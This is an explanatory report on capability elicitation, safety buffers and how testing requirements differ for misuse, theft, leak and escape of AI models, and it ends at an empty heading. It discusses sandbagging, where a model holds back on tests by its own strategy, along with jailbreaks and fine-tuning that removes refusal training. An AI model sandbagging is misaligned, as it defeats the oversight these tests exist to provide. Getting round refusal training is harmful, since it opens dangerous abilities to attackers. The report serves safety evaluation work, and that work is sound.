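# Capability elicitation and safety buffers: how the requirements differ for misuse, theft, leak and escape of AI models

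## Background: capability tests, elicitation and safety buffers

Capability elicitation is the use of methods such as prompting, adding tools or further training to get an AI model to show the most it can do in a test. A safety buffer, or safety margin, is the gap testers keep between the ability they measured and the level that would call for stronger precautions. Developers need both when they test models for dangerous abilities, because a test can understate what people will later get a model to do. The elicitation effort and buffer size they need depend on who might use or take the model.

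### Tests and thresholds

A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks related to a severe harm and scores the results. Most such tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or the ability to do long pieces of work, including AI research, without human help. They vary widely in cost. The cheapest in Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of industry practice, compares a new model with an older one that the developer judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it is probably safe too. Other tests check whether a model has a skill that experts think would help attackers past a major obstacle, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. The most realistic tests simulate much of the attack. Novices work through a harmless substitute for weapons production, some with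 the model and some without, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

Nobody can test the harm itself, so every result involves an inference. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates to the real setting. The result is an upper bound that the model should not exceed in use, but it is valid only if the testers elicited the model's best. The extrapolation is also uncertain. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk, partly because they examine one AI tool at a time while a real project might involve several.

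A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger precautions. For example, in August 2026, early results for OpenAI's model Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for hacking under its safety rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had begun to isolate its test environments, restrict the model's network and tools, and improve the encryption of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and modify). It also paused any work with Astra that fell short of the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems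 and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI still released Astra two days later, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A threshold of this sort therefore sets what the developer must have in place before release, without forbidding release altogether. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own defences.

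Thresholds also differ in what they measure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking refers to the additional harm expected from the model. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's "High" level, one step below "Critical", without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

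### Why an untouched model scores too low

OpenAI's phrase "with the right tools and access" matters because a developer who tests a model as it stands will often get a score below its real ability.

Refusals are the most obvious cause. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a biology test only because it declined to answer. Even attackers with few resources can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to defeat it, or with a little extra training of their own. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers therefore keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online review of how companies test, recommends testing a helpful-only model, meaning a version without refusal training, with no filters. A score with the safeguards on is still useful because it measures the model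 as customers would encounter it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing both scores, and its survey found that company reports rarely included both. Someone who has stolen the weights can remove the safeguards, so only the score without them is informative about that threat.

Poor tools can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published elicitation guidelines that list many "spurious" failures, which a small fix removes and which don't reflect the model's underlying ability. For example, a bug in the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks) may cut off part of the instructions. The model may also wait for confirmation from a human who is not there, or submit an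 unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR advises testers to fix such failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. It calls a failure "real" when there is no obvious fix, for instance when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. In those cases, it advises testers to make an honest attempt to improve the model's performance on practice tasks, then count any failures that remain in the final test as real.

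Too little computation also lowers the score. A model that checks every step may use up its allowance before it finishes, and a model given only one attempt may fail where an attacker would try again. METR's example protocol, a companion to the guidelines, sets the allowance at at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need.

The size of the shortfall depends on how much work the developer has already done. In an experiment from the same month, METR (2024) ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly programming and research questions. The raw model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same simple scaffolding. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. This raised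 the success rate to 38%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model competently for such work. But it could only fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples) through OpenAI's service, and it thought that someone with full access to the weights might do substantially better.

Elicitation can make a very large difference when the first testers made no effort at it. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, involved no elicitation. Google researchers used basic techniques to raise performance on one class of its tests from 5% to 100%, according to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*. GPT-4 is now an old model, and neither set of numbers should carry over to current ones. The lesson in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, still applies: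 a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test set-up unless it explains how the testers elicited the capability.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

METR's guidelines give three reasons for measuring a model after some post-training enhancement, meaning any improvement that comes after the main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, tools or more computation per answer. One is that somebody may modify the model itself: a thief may steal it, the developer may publish it, or the developer's own staff may alter it. Another holds even if the weights are perfectly secure. A widely deployed model has a great many users, they will try a great many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a ceiling on what the cleverest of them will find. The remaining reason concerns trust in the developer, who may have tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while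 it keeps most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that trick harder to pull off. (A model may also hold back by its own strategy; researchers use the word sandbagging for both cases.)

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by its own method when it wrote the guidelines, and it offered the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Its reasons do not depend on the details of the method, though, and they already apply to two different opponents, one who can retrain the model and one who can only prompt it.

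The elicitation gap is the difference between the capabilities a test drew out of a model and those a given attacker could draw out, so the same test leaves different gaps for different attackers. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources and available techniques. A lone amateur may have only public tools and well-known jailbreaks, while a sophisticated group may be able to remove the safety training altogether. Companies do not always make this match explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 50% on this point because its framework listed sensible techniques (prompting, fine-tuning and tool use) but did not connect them to how hard an attacker would try.

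METR's practical standard is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve on the result. If a team at the developer spends a month and cannot get much more out of the model, METR counts that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR notes that this evidence can fail if the team was unlucky and missed a simple trick, or if general progress in the field later makes those gains easy.

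### The safety buffer

A safety buffer is meant to cover both failures. Engineers who calculate that a bridge will give way under 40 tonnes post a much lower limit, because their calculation may have missed a flaw in the steel, the steel will rust, and years may pass before the next inspection. A safety buffer likewise leaves room in a test score for ability that the testers failed to draw out, and sometimes for the gains that better techniques will bring later. Some developers also want the buffer to give them months of warning before a model reaches the real threshold.

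The look-ahead period is the time for which a test result must stay valid before the developer can test again and act. Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a release, so a model may show an ability some months later that it did not show at launch. Testing more often therefore allows a smaller buffer, and *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests testing every three months by default. A large buffer can also make up for weak elicitation, but only partly, because the gain from decent to excellent elicitation can be large and is hard to predict. The developer adjusts a score upward for the expected gains before comparing it with the threshold.

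A wider buffer is not always better, because a very wide one triggers expensive precautions for models that could do little harm. METR designed its protocol partly to avoid such excessive caution. In August 2026, OpenAI made reasonable use of what was effectively a buffer, though it did not call it one. It tightened security when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, about three weeks before it concluded that the model had.

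### What a score permits

METR's example protocol ties test scores to four actions a developer may want to take: possessing the weights, using the model internally, deploying it, and building a stronger version. Each action needs its own threshold because it exposes the model to different people.

| Action | Who then has a chance to misuse or take the model |
|---|---|
| Possessing the weights | Outside thieves, and insiders who can copy the files |
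| Using the model internally | Employees; the model can also act on the company's own systems |
| Deploying it | Customers or the general public, through the developer's service |
| Building a stronger version | Anyone who could steal or abuse the successor, which the developer will hold before its final tests |

A developer that first tests a model at release has already held the weights for months, during which they could have been stolen. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends testing during training for theft, before internal use for escape, and before external release for misuse, with further rounds afterwards as users and developers get better at elicitation. METR adds that a developer that decides to train a larger model will possess whatever capabilities result, so the current model's score has to leave a safety margin for the next model. OpenAI's *Managing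 frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Deployment and loss of the weights

Intended deployment is the use of a model through channels that its developer set up and still controls. Users of these channels differ in their depth of access, which is how much of the model they can see and change. One user may have only a filtered chat window, while another may be able to fine-tune the model through the developer's service. In either case, the developer can still make some post-deployment corrections, such as banning accounts, tightening filters, restricting functions or withdrawing the model.

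A developer loses that control when it loses the weights. An outside attacker may take them (theft), an insider or an accident may let them out (leak), or the model may get out through its own actions (escape). A developer that publishes the weights on purpose gives up the same control, but chooses when. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of access as a multiplier on expected harm. They set public access through a developer's service at 1. Restricted access falls below 1, and open weights can exceed it, because anyone can then copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. The values are their own illustrative assumptions, and they regard the multiplier as the part of their model with the weakest evidence.

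The loss also changes what a test has to prove. Redwood Research treats the testers, or red team, as a stand-in for the attacker, and the test is valid if they are at least as capable as the attacker. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a deployed model. But people who use published weights can draw on the work of the entire machine-learning research community over the coming years, and no red team can match that. While the software stays secure on the developer's servers, the developer can address this problem by repeating the test as techniques improve and responding to the results. After a theft, the developer can still repeat the test on its own copy, but it can't switch off the stolen one if the result is bad.

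*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* mentions only in a bracketed aside that the requirements for elicitation and safety buffers depend on the threat, without developing the point. The requirements must be strictest where an attacker has the weights and nobody can undo the loss. For misuse of a deployed model, they vary with how deep the users' access goes and how much the developer can still correct after release.

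## How a test score is adjusted before it is compared with a threshold

A developer adjusts a test score upward before comparing it with a threshold, because the score records what one team got a model to do on one occasion, while the threshold concerns what other people will be able to do with that model later. METR's example protocol of March 2024 contains a full procedure for this adjustment. METR wrote it for models that can complete harmful projects from start to finish without human help, but most of the steps also apply to other dangers.

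### METR's procedure

The developer begins with its risk tolerance, the probability of catastrophe it will accept. METR gives the example of a risk below 1% over a company's lifetime, which may mean keeping the risk from the next few increases in scale below 0.1%. METR does not recommend this tolerance and notes that most industries tolerate far less risk.

The next step is threat modelling, in which the developer estimates how likely a model with a given score is to be able to cause a catastrophe, and so finds the lowest score that a dangerous model could plausibly have. METR had begun part of this work, asking what an AI system would need in order to acquire, pay for and maintain its own chips at scale. The risk tolerance and the threat model together determine the threshold.

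Then the developer measures the model. METR sorts its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6 at 64 to 256 hours. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a number L. The model's time horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

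In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. These results give an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. METR wanted an evenly spaced scale so that developers could use it to express a safety buffer and study how the score rises with more computation or elicitation. A percentage of tasks solved is awkward for this because it cannot exceed 100%, so a success rate of 60% cannot double.

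The success rates are averages over repeated runs, so a model gets little credit for a task it manages once in ten attempts. METR defends this because its tasks are mostly routine steps, and a model with a 10% chance of completing each step would almost never get through dozens in a row. It would treat a task such as building a biological weapon differently, since a single success in many attempts may be enough. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), which describes a method for testing models straight after their main training, has a separate measure for each case. "Pass@k" captures whether the model can solve a task at all within k attempts, and "Intersection@n" counts the tasks it solves in every one of n runs. Pass@k matters for an attacker who can check the output and try again, while a model working unattended needs to do well on Intersection@n.

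The last two steps are to adjust the score and compare it with the threshold for the action the developer wants to take. The adjustment depends on that action. For example, a developer that plans to publish the weights has to account for other people's fine-tuning.

METR did not feel it could defend any general mapping from scores to precautions. It offered only a "very conservative" bound: if a model's horizon is below one hour, possessing, using or deploying it, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for more efficient algorithms), is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. That bound does not help with today's leading models. A reply on METR's behalf to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* described the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as too long for METR to measure accurately.

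A crossed threshold does not always call for expensive precautions at once. Because the test was crude, METR thought the right response would often be to pause and build a better one. It also saw a risk that a developer under commercial pressure could write the new test to get the result it wants.

### Which failures count

A tester has to decide which failed runs are real failures. METR classes failures as real, spurious or tradeoffs. It has the tester first improve the model on a set of practice tasks, then run a separate final test.

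| Category | What it means | On the practice tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it, and the fix works for nearly any set of tasks | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | Make an honest attempt to improve the model | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for these tasks but may do harm on others | Make a reasonable attempt, or decide to patch it | Leave it as a failure, unless the tester chose to patch it |

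An attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot spurious failures, and the same mistake recurs in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task will be easier than it is. Failures that involve tradeoffs are harder to handle. A browsing tool may misread certain websites, each of which needs its own patch, or an agent (a model working through a task with tools) may rely too much on one tool at the expense of another. METR lets the tester either treat such failures as spurious and fix them wherever they appear, or address at least the five most important types of failure on the practice tasks and then count those that remain as real.

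OpenAI found a spurious failure in July 2026, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffolding discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a reason to prefer the higher score, but the fix was two settings that it already used in its own products, so an attacker would get them without extra work.

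In *DCAS* (2026), coding models that researchers had fine-tuned for a particular scaffold all did worse on at least one scaffold they had not trained on, and their scores varied much more from scaffold to scaffold than those of their base models. *DCAS* concludes that a score from the training scaffold overstates the model's ability. A safety tester worries instead about understating it, because an attacker will pick whichever scaffold works best. METR therefore tells testers who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the best-performing one.

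Sorting failures requires judgment, which testers could abuse. METR suggests that a third party read the records of the final test and confirm that each counted failure had a permitted reason. If the score drops significantly after testers exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, since these corrections should only raise the score. METR had not shown by experiment that the three categories are natural or that failures within them behave as it expected. It proposed checking results afterward by having another team try to beat them and by seeing later whether the projected score was right.

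### The adjustment as a product

METR describes the adjustment in words. With a score in hours of task length, it is simplest to write it as a product:

measured capability × elicitation gap × growth during the look-ahead period × measurement error < capability threshold

The elicitation gap is a ratio here. If an attacker using today's methods could get the model to do tasks twice as long as the testers managed, the gap is 2×. Growth is the further multiple that new methods or more training will add before the developer can test again and act on the result. Measurement error allows for the chance that the model is better than its score because the testers ran too few attempts or chose unrepresentative tasks. The safety buffer is the product of these three factors. If it is 2, the measured score has to stay below half the threshold.

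On METR's level scale, the same calculation is done by addition, because each level stands for a factor of four. A 2× buffer equals half a level, and a 16× buffer equals two levels.

If a developer chooses a pessimistic value for every factor, the product is much more pessimistic than any single value, because all the pessimistic cases would have to occur together. It is also easy to count one gain twice, once in the elicitation gap and once in growth. The elicitation gap covers prompting tricks that attackers already know, and growth covers tricks that will be published later.

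### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and no developer uses them. Suppose the threshold is a task length of 16 hours and the testers measured 4 hours. Suppose also that the measurement could be off by a factor of 1.5, and that better methods make a given model 1.5 times as capable every year. The developer wants to know whether it can offer the model through a monitored service, and what would happen if someone stole a copy.

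| | Monitored service | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Elicitation gap | 1.3× | 2× |
| Look-ahead period | 4 months | 3 years |
| Growth at 1.5× a year | 1.14× | 3.4× |
| Measurement error | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Adjusted capability | about 8.9 hours | about 40 hours |
| Compared with 16 hours | Passes | Fails |
| Highest measured score that would pass | about 7.2 hours | about 1.6 hours |

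The model and the test are the same in both columns. The thief has a larger elicitation gap because he can retrain the model, and a longer look-ahead period because he keeps the copy. The look-ahead period for the service is only four months, on the assumption that the developer will test again by then and can restrict or withdraw the model if the result is bad.

Most of the difference comes from growth over time. Even if the thief could elicit no more capability than the testers did (a gap of 1×), three years of growth and the measurement error would raise the score to about 20 hours. With a gap of 2×, the stolen copy reaches the threshold after about eight and a half months.

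The growth rate is also the number that a developer is least likely to know, and an error in it matters much more when the look-ahead period is long. If methods improved by 3× a year instead of 1.5×, the adjusted score for the service would rise to about 11 hours, which still passes. The score for the stolen copy, which has a longer look-ahead period, would rise to more than 300 hours.

### Trading elicitation against the buffer

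Better elicitation and a larger buffer can partly replace each other. In the example, users of the monitored service could get the model to complete tasks of 5.2 hours today (4 hours × 1.3). Suppose a less diligent team had tested the same model and measured only 2 hours. The true gap would then be 2.6×, but the team could not know that. If it assumed 1.3×, its adjusted score would be about 4.5 hours, half of what it should be. If it cautiously assumed 5×, the adjusted score would be about 17 hours, and the developer would take precautions that the model did not yet require.

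Extra elicitation does not, on average, lower the adjusted score, because the measured capability rises as the gap shrinks. The developer gains a better estimate of the gap and no longer has to assume the worst. Redwood Research similarly allows elicitation to be imprecise as long as the safety margin covers what it missed. But more elicitation cannot reduce uncertainty about the growth factor, because work on today's methods will not show what people invent in two years' time.

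Elicitation takes staff time and computation. METR aimed to keep each evaluation under a month and under $2 million. Ten a year would cost up to $20 million, and METR thought much more than that might start to be a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. It set the computing budget at twice the cost of human labour, partly because agents in 2024 rarely made good use of much more.

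That has changed, at least for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular let models use many more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than testers normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual allowance. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's later simulation of an attack on a corporate network, models were still making progress at up to 100 million tokens.

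In AISI's tests, a single long run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are run many times, and because each doubling of the token allowance adds only roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so gaining another five points would require about 100 million tokens.

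Irregular plots the cost per success against the token allowance. The cost falls as a larger allowance turns failures into successes, then rises as the extra tokens go into runs that are already hopeless. The lowest point on the curve is a sensible place to stop for a tester with many tasks to get through, but it may be a poor guide to how much an attacker would spend, since an attacker needs only one success and would pay more for it.

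A larger buffer takes no extra work to calculate, but it can trigger precautions before they are needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, notes that such measures are often costly and can get in the way of beneficial uses. If a model is far below the threshold, even a wide buffer is unlikely to trigger them, so the developer can save effort by running a rough test. Close to the threshold, a week of further elicitation may prevent months of unnecessary restrictions, or show that the restrictions are overdue.

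### How large the elicitation gap is

METR's experiment with GPT-4 in March 2024 is the usual starting point, though now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, and METR's further work raised it only to 38%. The 30% and 38% figures are each uncertain by about six points either way. The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

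METR lists reasons why these figures could be too high or too low. It chose tasks of medium difficulty, where differences between agents show up most, and spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, both of which would exaggerate the gap. But few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI had probably done less tuning and more easy gains might remain, and METR left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations.

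The gain of eight percentage points must be converted into a multiple of task length before it can be used in the product. On METR's level scale, a gain of eight points on three of the seven levels would add 0.24 to L and multiply the horizon by about 1.4. The same gain on all seven levels would multiply it by about 2.2. This conversion is rough because the GPT-4 experiment used a different set of tasks, but the results are similar to the illustrative gaps of 1.3× and 2×.

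Newer measurements disagree considerably. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested whether two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, get better performance from their models than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds do, and found no significant difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead only 14.5% of the time for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

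Four months later, Starace (2026) reported a much larger effect in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He ran five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only six points.

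The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. He had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but among the Anthropic models the most capable one gained the most on the harder tasks, which is probably his most useful result. Starace also cites an earlier forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

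The largest recent gap comes from ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3 and tested GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of scaffolding in September 2026. In the standard scaffolding, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other scaffolding preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. At Astra's low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize still publishes the standard score because it allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score is the relevant one for a danger threshold, since users will have the features of the second scaffolding.

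These results are consistent if the gap between two set-ups depends mainly on what the weaker one gets wrong. METR compared two competent scaffolds and found little difference in performance. The ARC-AGI-3 scaffolding discarded information that the models had learned to rely on, which greatly reduced their scores. A developer that tests its own model in the same set-up it provides to customers should be closer to METR's case than to ARC Prize's, but an outside tester with a generic scaffold may not be.

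The one other unit in use is training computation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved models about as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. How much each kind of enhancement contributes depends on the attacker's access. Of all these measurements, only AISI's hacking tests focus on a dangerous ability, and they vary the amount of computation rather than the user's skill.

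### Growth between tests

A model's capabilities can grow without any change to its weights. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, "sometimes long after initial release".

The rate at which this happens could change if AI systems learn to do the work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents post-train raw models on their own. As of March 2026, no agent consistently did better than showing the raw model a few examples, and all fell far short of the developers' own tuned versions, which averaged 51.1%. But GPT-5.2 raised one model's score on a school mathematics test from 20.4% to nearly 56%. If later agents can achieve such gains across models and tests, a thief will need far less help from skilled people, and the assumption of 1.5× a year will be too low.

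Further training is the other source of growth, and it matters most before release, when the developer keeps improving a model after testing it. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some of the published tests used an early internal version that was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that outside partners received in April 2026 was much stronger. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version completed AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. A developer that relied on the early test would have underestimated the model it released.

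Growth from one model to the next can be estimated from past trends. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The next two models it reported on beat both trends.

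In the worked example, if the developer kept training its model for four months before the next test, one doubling per 4.7 months would mean growth of 1.8×. The adjusted score for the monitored service would then be about 14 hours, just under the threshold. After six months, it would be about 19 hours. The trend covers one narrow set of tasks and combines improvements of every kind, so it is a rough guide to growth within a single training run.

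Developers respond by expressing the buffer in units they can schedule around. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the practice: a company sets its buffer in effective compute or in months, and defines a test result that means the model is that far from the threshold. METR likewise discusses testing at every doubling of effective compute. (Companies' actual intervals differ.)

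All of this assumes that warning signs appear early enough, and in *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that anyone can justify that assumption. A developer looks for a precursor ability, a lesser skill that should appear before the dangerous one, and counts on running its next test before the dangerous one arrives. But nobody has a method for predicting how much computation separates the two, or whether any does. They might appear together because both depend on some third factor. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. Frequent testing is a weaker safeguard, which reduces the risk of a surprise but cannot rule out a jump in ability between two tests.

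### Measurement error

Some measurement error is due to chance. METR found that success on a task can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and the same prompt. If a developer's case depends on being 95% confident that the model is below a threshold, METR tells it to check the confidence interval, the range within which the true score probably lies. If the interval includes the threshold, the developer either reruns all the tasks until the interval excludes it, with a statistical correction for deciding when to stop based on the results, or treats the model as above the threshold.

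Repeating a test does not help if its tasks are unrepresentative. The reply on METR's behalf to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* acknowledged that the confidence intervals on METR's time horizons are large, mostly because of uncertainty about the set of tasks, and that METR has too few long tasks. It maintained that differences between models are still generally significant, which makes sense if all models are tested on the same imperfect tasks. But a developer comparing a score with a fixed threshold needs to know the absolute level, so it has to account for the full uncertainty. The worked example uses a factor of 1.5 for this.

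METR saw little value in raising the confidence level from 95% to 99%, because it thought most of the uncertainty would be about whether the threshold itself is set at the right level. None of the three factors corrects for an error in the threshold.

### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always find some way to make a model do a little better on a task, so they need a rule for when to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the goal as finding the score the model could likely reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It also considers a stricter rule, that testers should put in more effort than the attacker would, after adjusting for the quality of the work, but finds it "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". It leaves open how much effort is right.

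Redwood Research, by contrast, uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work that puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. It judges whether the red team is a good enough stand-in for the attackers by a fairly simple comparison of how many people each side has and how skilled they are. New research does not invalidate the comparison as long as the red team reruns its tests, because the team has access to published techniques as soon as the attackers do.

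Google DeepMind wants an estimate of the capability an attacker would reach and Redwood wants an upper bound on it, but the two positions are closer than they look. If a team aims only to match the attacker, it will sometimes fall short, and the elicitation gap then has to cover the shortfall. A team that clearly outclasses the attacker can set the gap at 1×, and the result will still overstate what the attacker could do. Which approach is better depends on the costs already described. A company's red team will easily outclass an amateur using a monitored service, but it may be unable to match the effort of a government's intelligence service.

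Testers also have better access to the model, an advantage that takes them little effort. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that developers might be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation against misuse if evaluators can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. These evaluators could get more out of the model than their opponents with the same effort. They lose this advantage once an attacker has the weights.

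To apply either rule, a developer has to describe its attackers in some detail. AISI separates their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers), and the computation they can afford. A virologist with no programming experience and a criminal hacking group would have different strengths, so a single "effort level" would misdescribe both. Companies' descriptions tend to be vaguer. One provider's framework requires that the resources used for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the provider 75% for this requirement, but still called for it to state what resources it thought those actors had.

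A developer can also test its red team directly. METR recommends trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which its makers have trained not to show an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Since the makers know what the model can do, they can see how much of that ability the team recovers without the password. *The Elicitation Game* uses such models to compare elicitation techniques.

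If the concern is that a model might act on its own, there is no human attacker whose elicitation effort testers could match. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers must then get close to the limit of what the model can do, but they see no way at present to justify a claim that testers have done so.

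## Misuse of a deployed model: how depth of access sets the elicitation required

People who misuse a deployed model must go through the developer's service, so the enhancements they can apply depend on what the service lets them change. A customer with a chat window can reword a request, while one who can fine-tune the model may be able to train its refusals away. Testers who know what access the developer plans to sell can work out which enhancements to try and how large an elicitation gap to assume for the rest.

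### Four levels of access

| Access | Enhancements the user can apply | Test model that stands in for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered chat | Wording, solved examples, jailbreaks, and whatever tools the developer built in | The product as sold, plus a helpful-only version with the same tools |
| Programming interface | All of these, plus the user's own tools and scaffolding, repeated attempts and large computation budgets | A helpful-only model in the best available scaffold, with a budget the attacker could afford |
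| Fine-tuning through the service | All of these, plus training on examples the user chooses | A version that the testers have fine-tuned on the dangerous subject |
| Vetted access with fewer safeguards | Usually those of the programming interface, with fewer refusals and filters in the way | The vetted version itself, with experts directing it |

When people use a model through a chat window, the developer chooses its tools and decides how long it may work on an answer. Testing the product as sold shows what a user would get from it today. Testing a helpful-only version with the same tools shows what the user would get if a jailbreak worked perfectly.

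A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer can connect new tools, run hundreds of attempts and keep the one that works, and pay for much more computation than a chat product would use on one question. Testing the chat product would give little evidence of what this customer could get the model to do.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the service, they supply training examples and the developer's system trains a private copy, which they can use without holding the weights. The developer can inspect the examples and reject some, but a small number may be enough to break the model's refusal training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples did this to GPT-3.5. A helpful-only model does not fully show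 what this customer could do, because they can also teach their copy more about the dangerous subject.

Under vetted access, the developer checks who its customers are and then relaxes refusals or filters for them. It has to consider both a dishonest customer and a criminal who takes over an honest customer's account.

The table is not a strict ranking, because a customer who can fine-tune the model may still face filters that a vetted customer avoids, while the vetted customer may be unable to fine-tune. A developer that offers both kinds of access has to test each one, and test them together if any customer can have both.

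### Compute-equivalent gain

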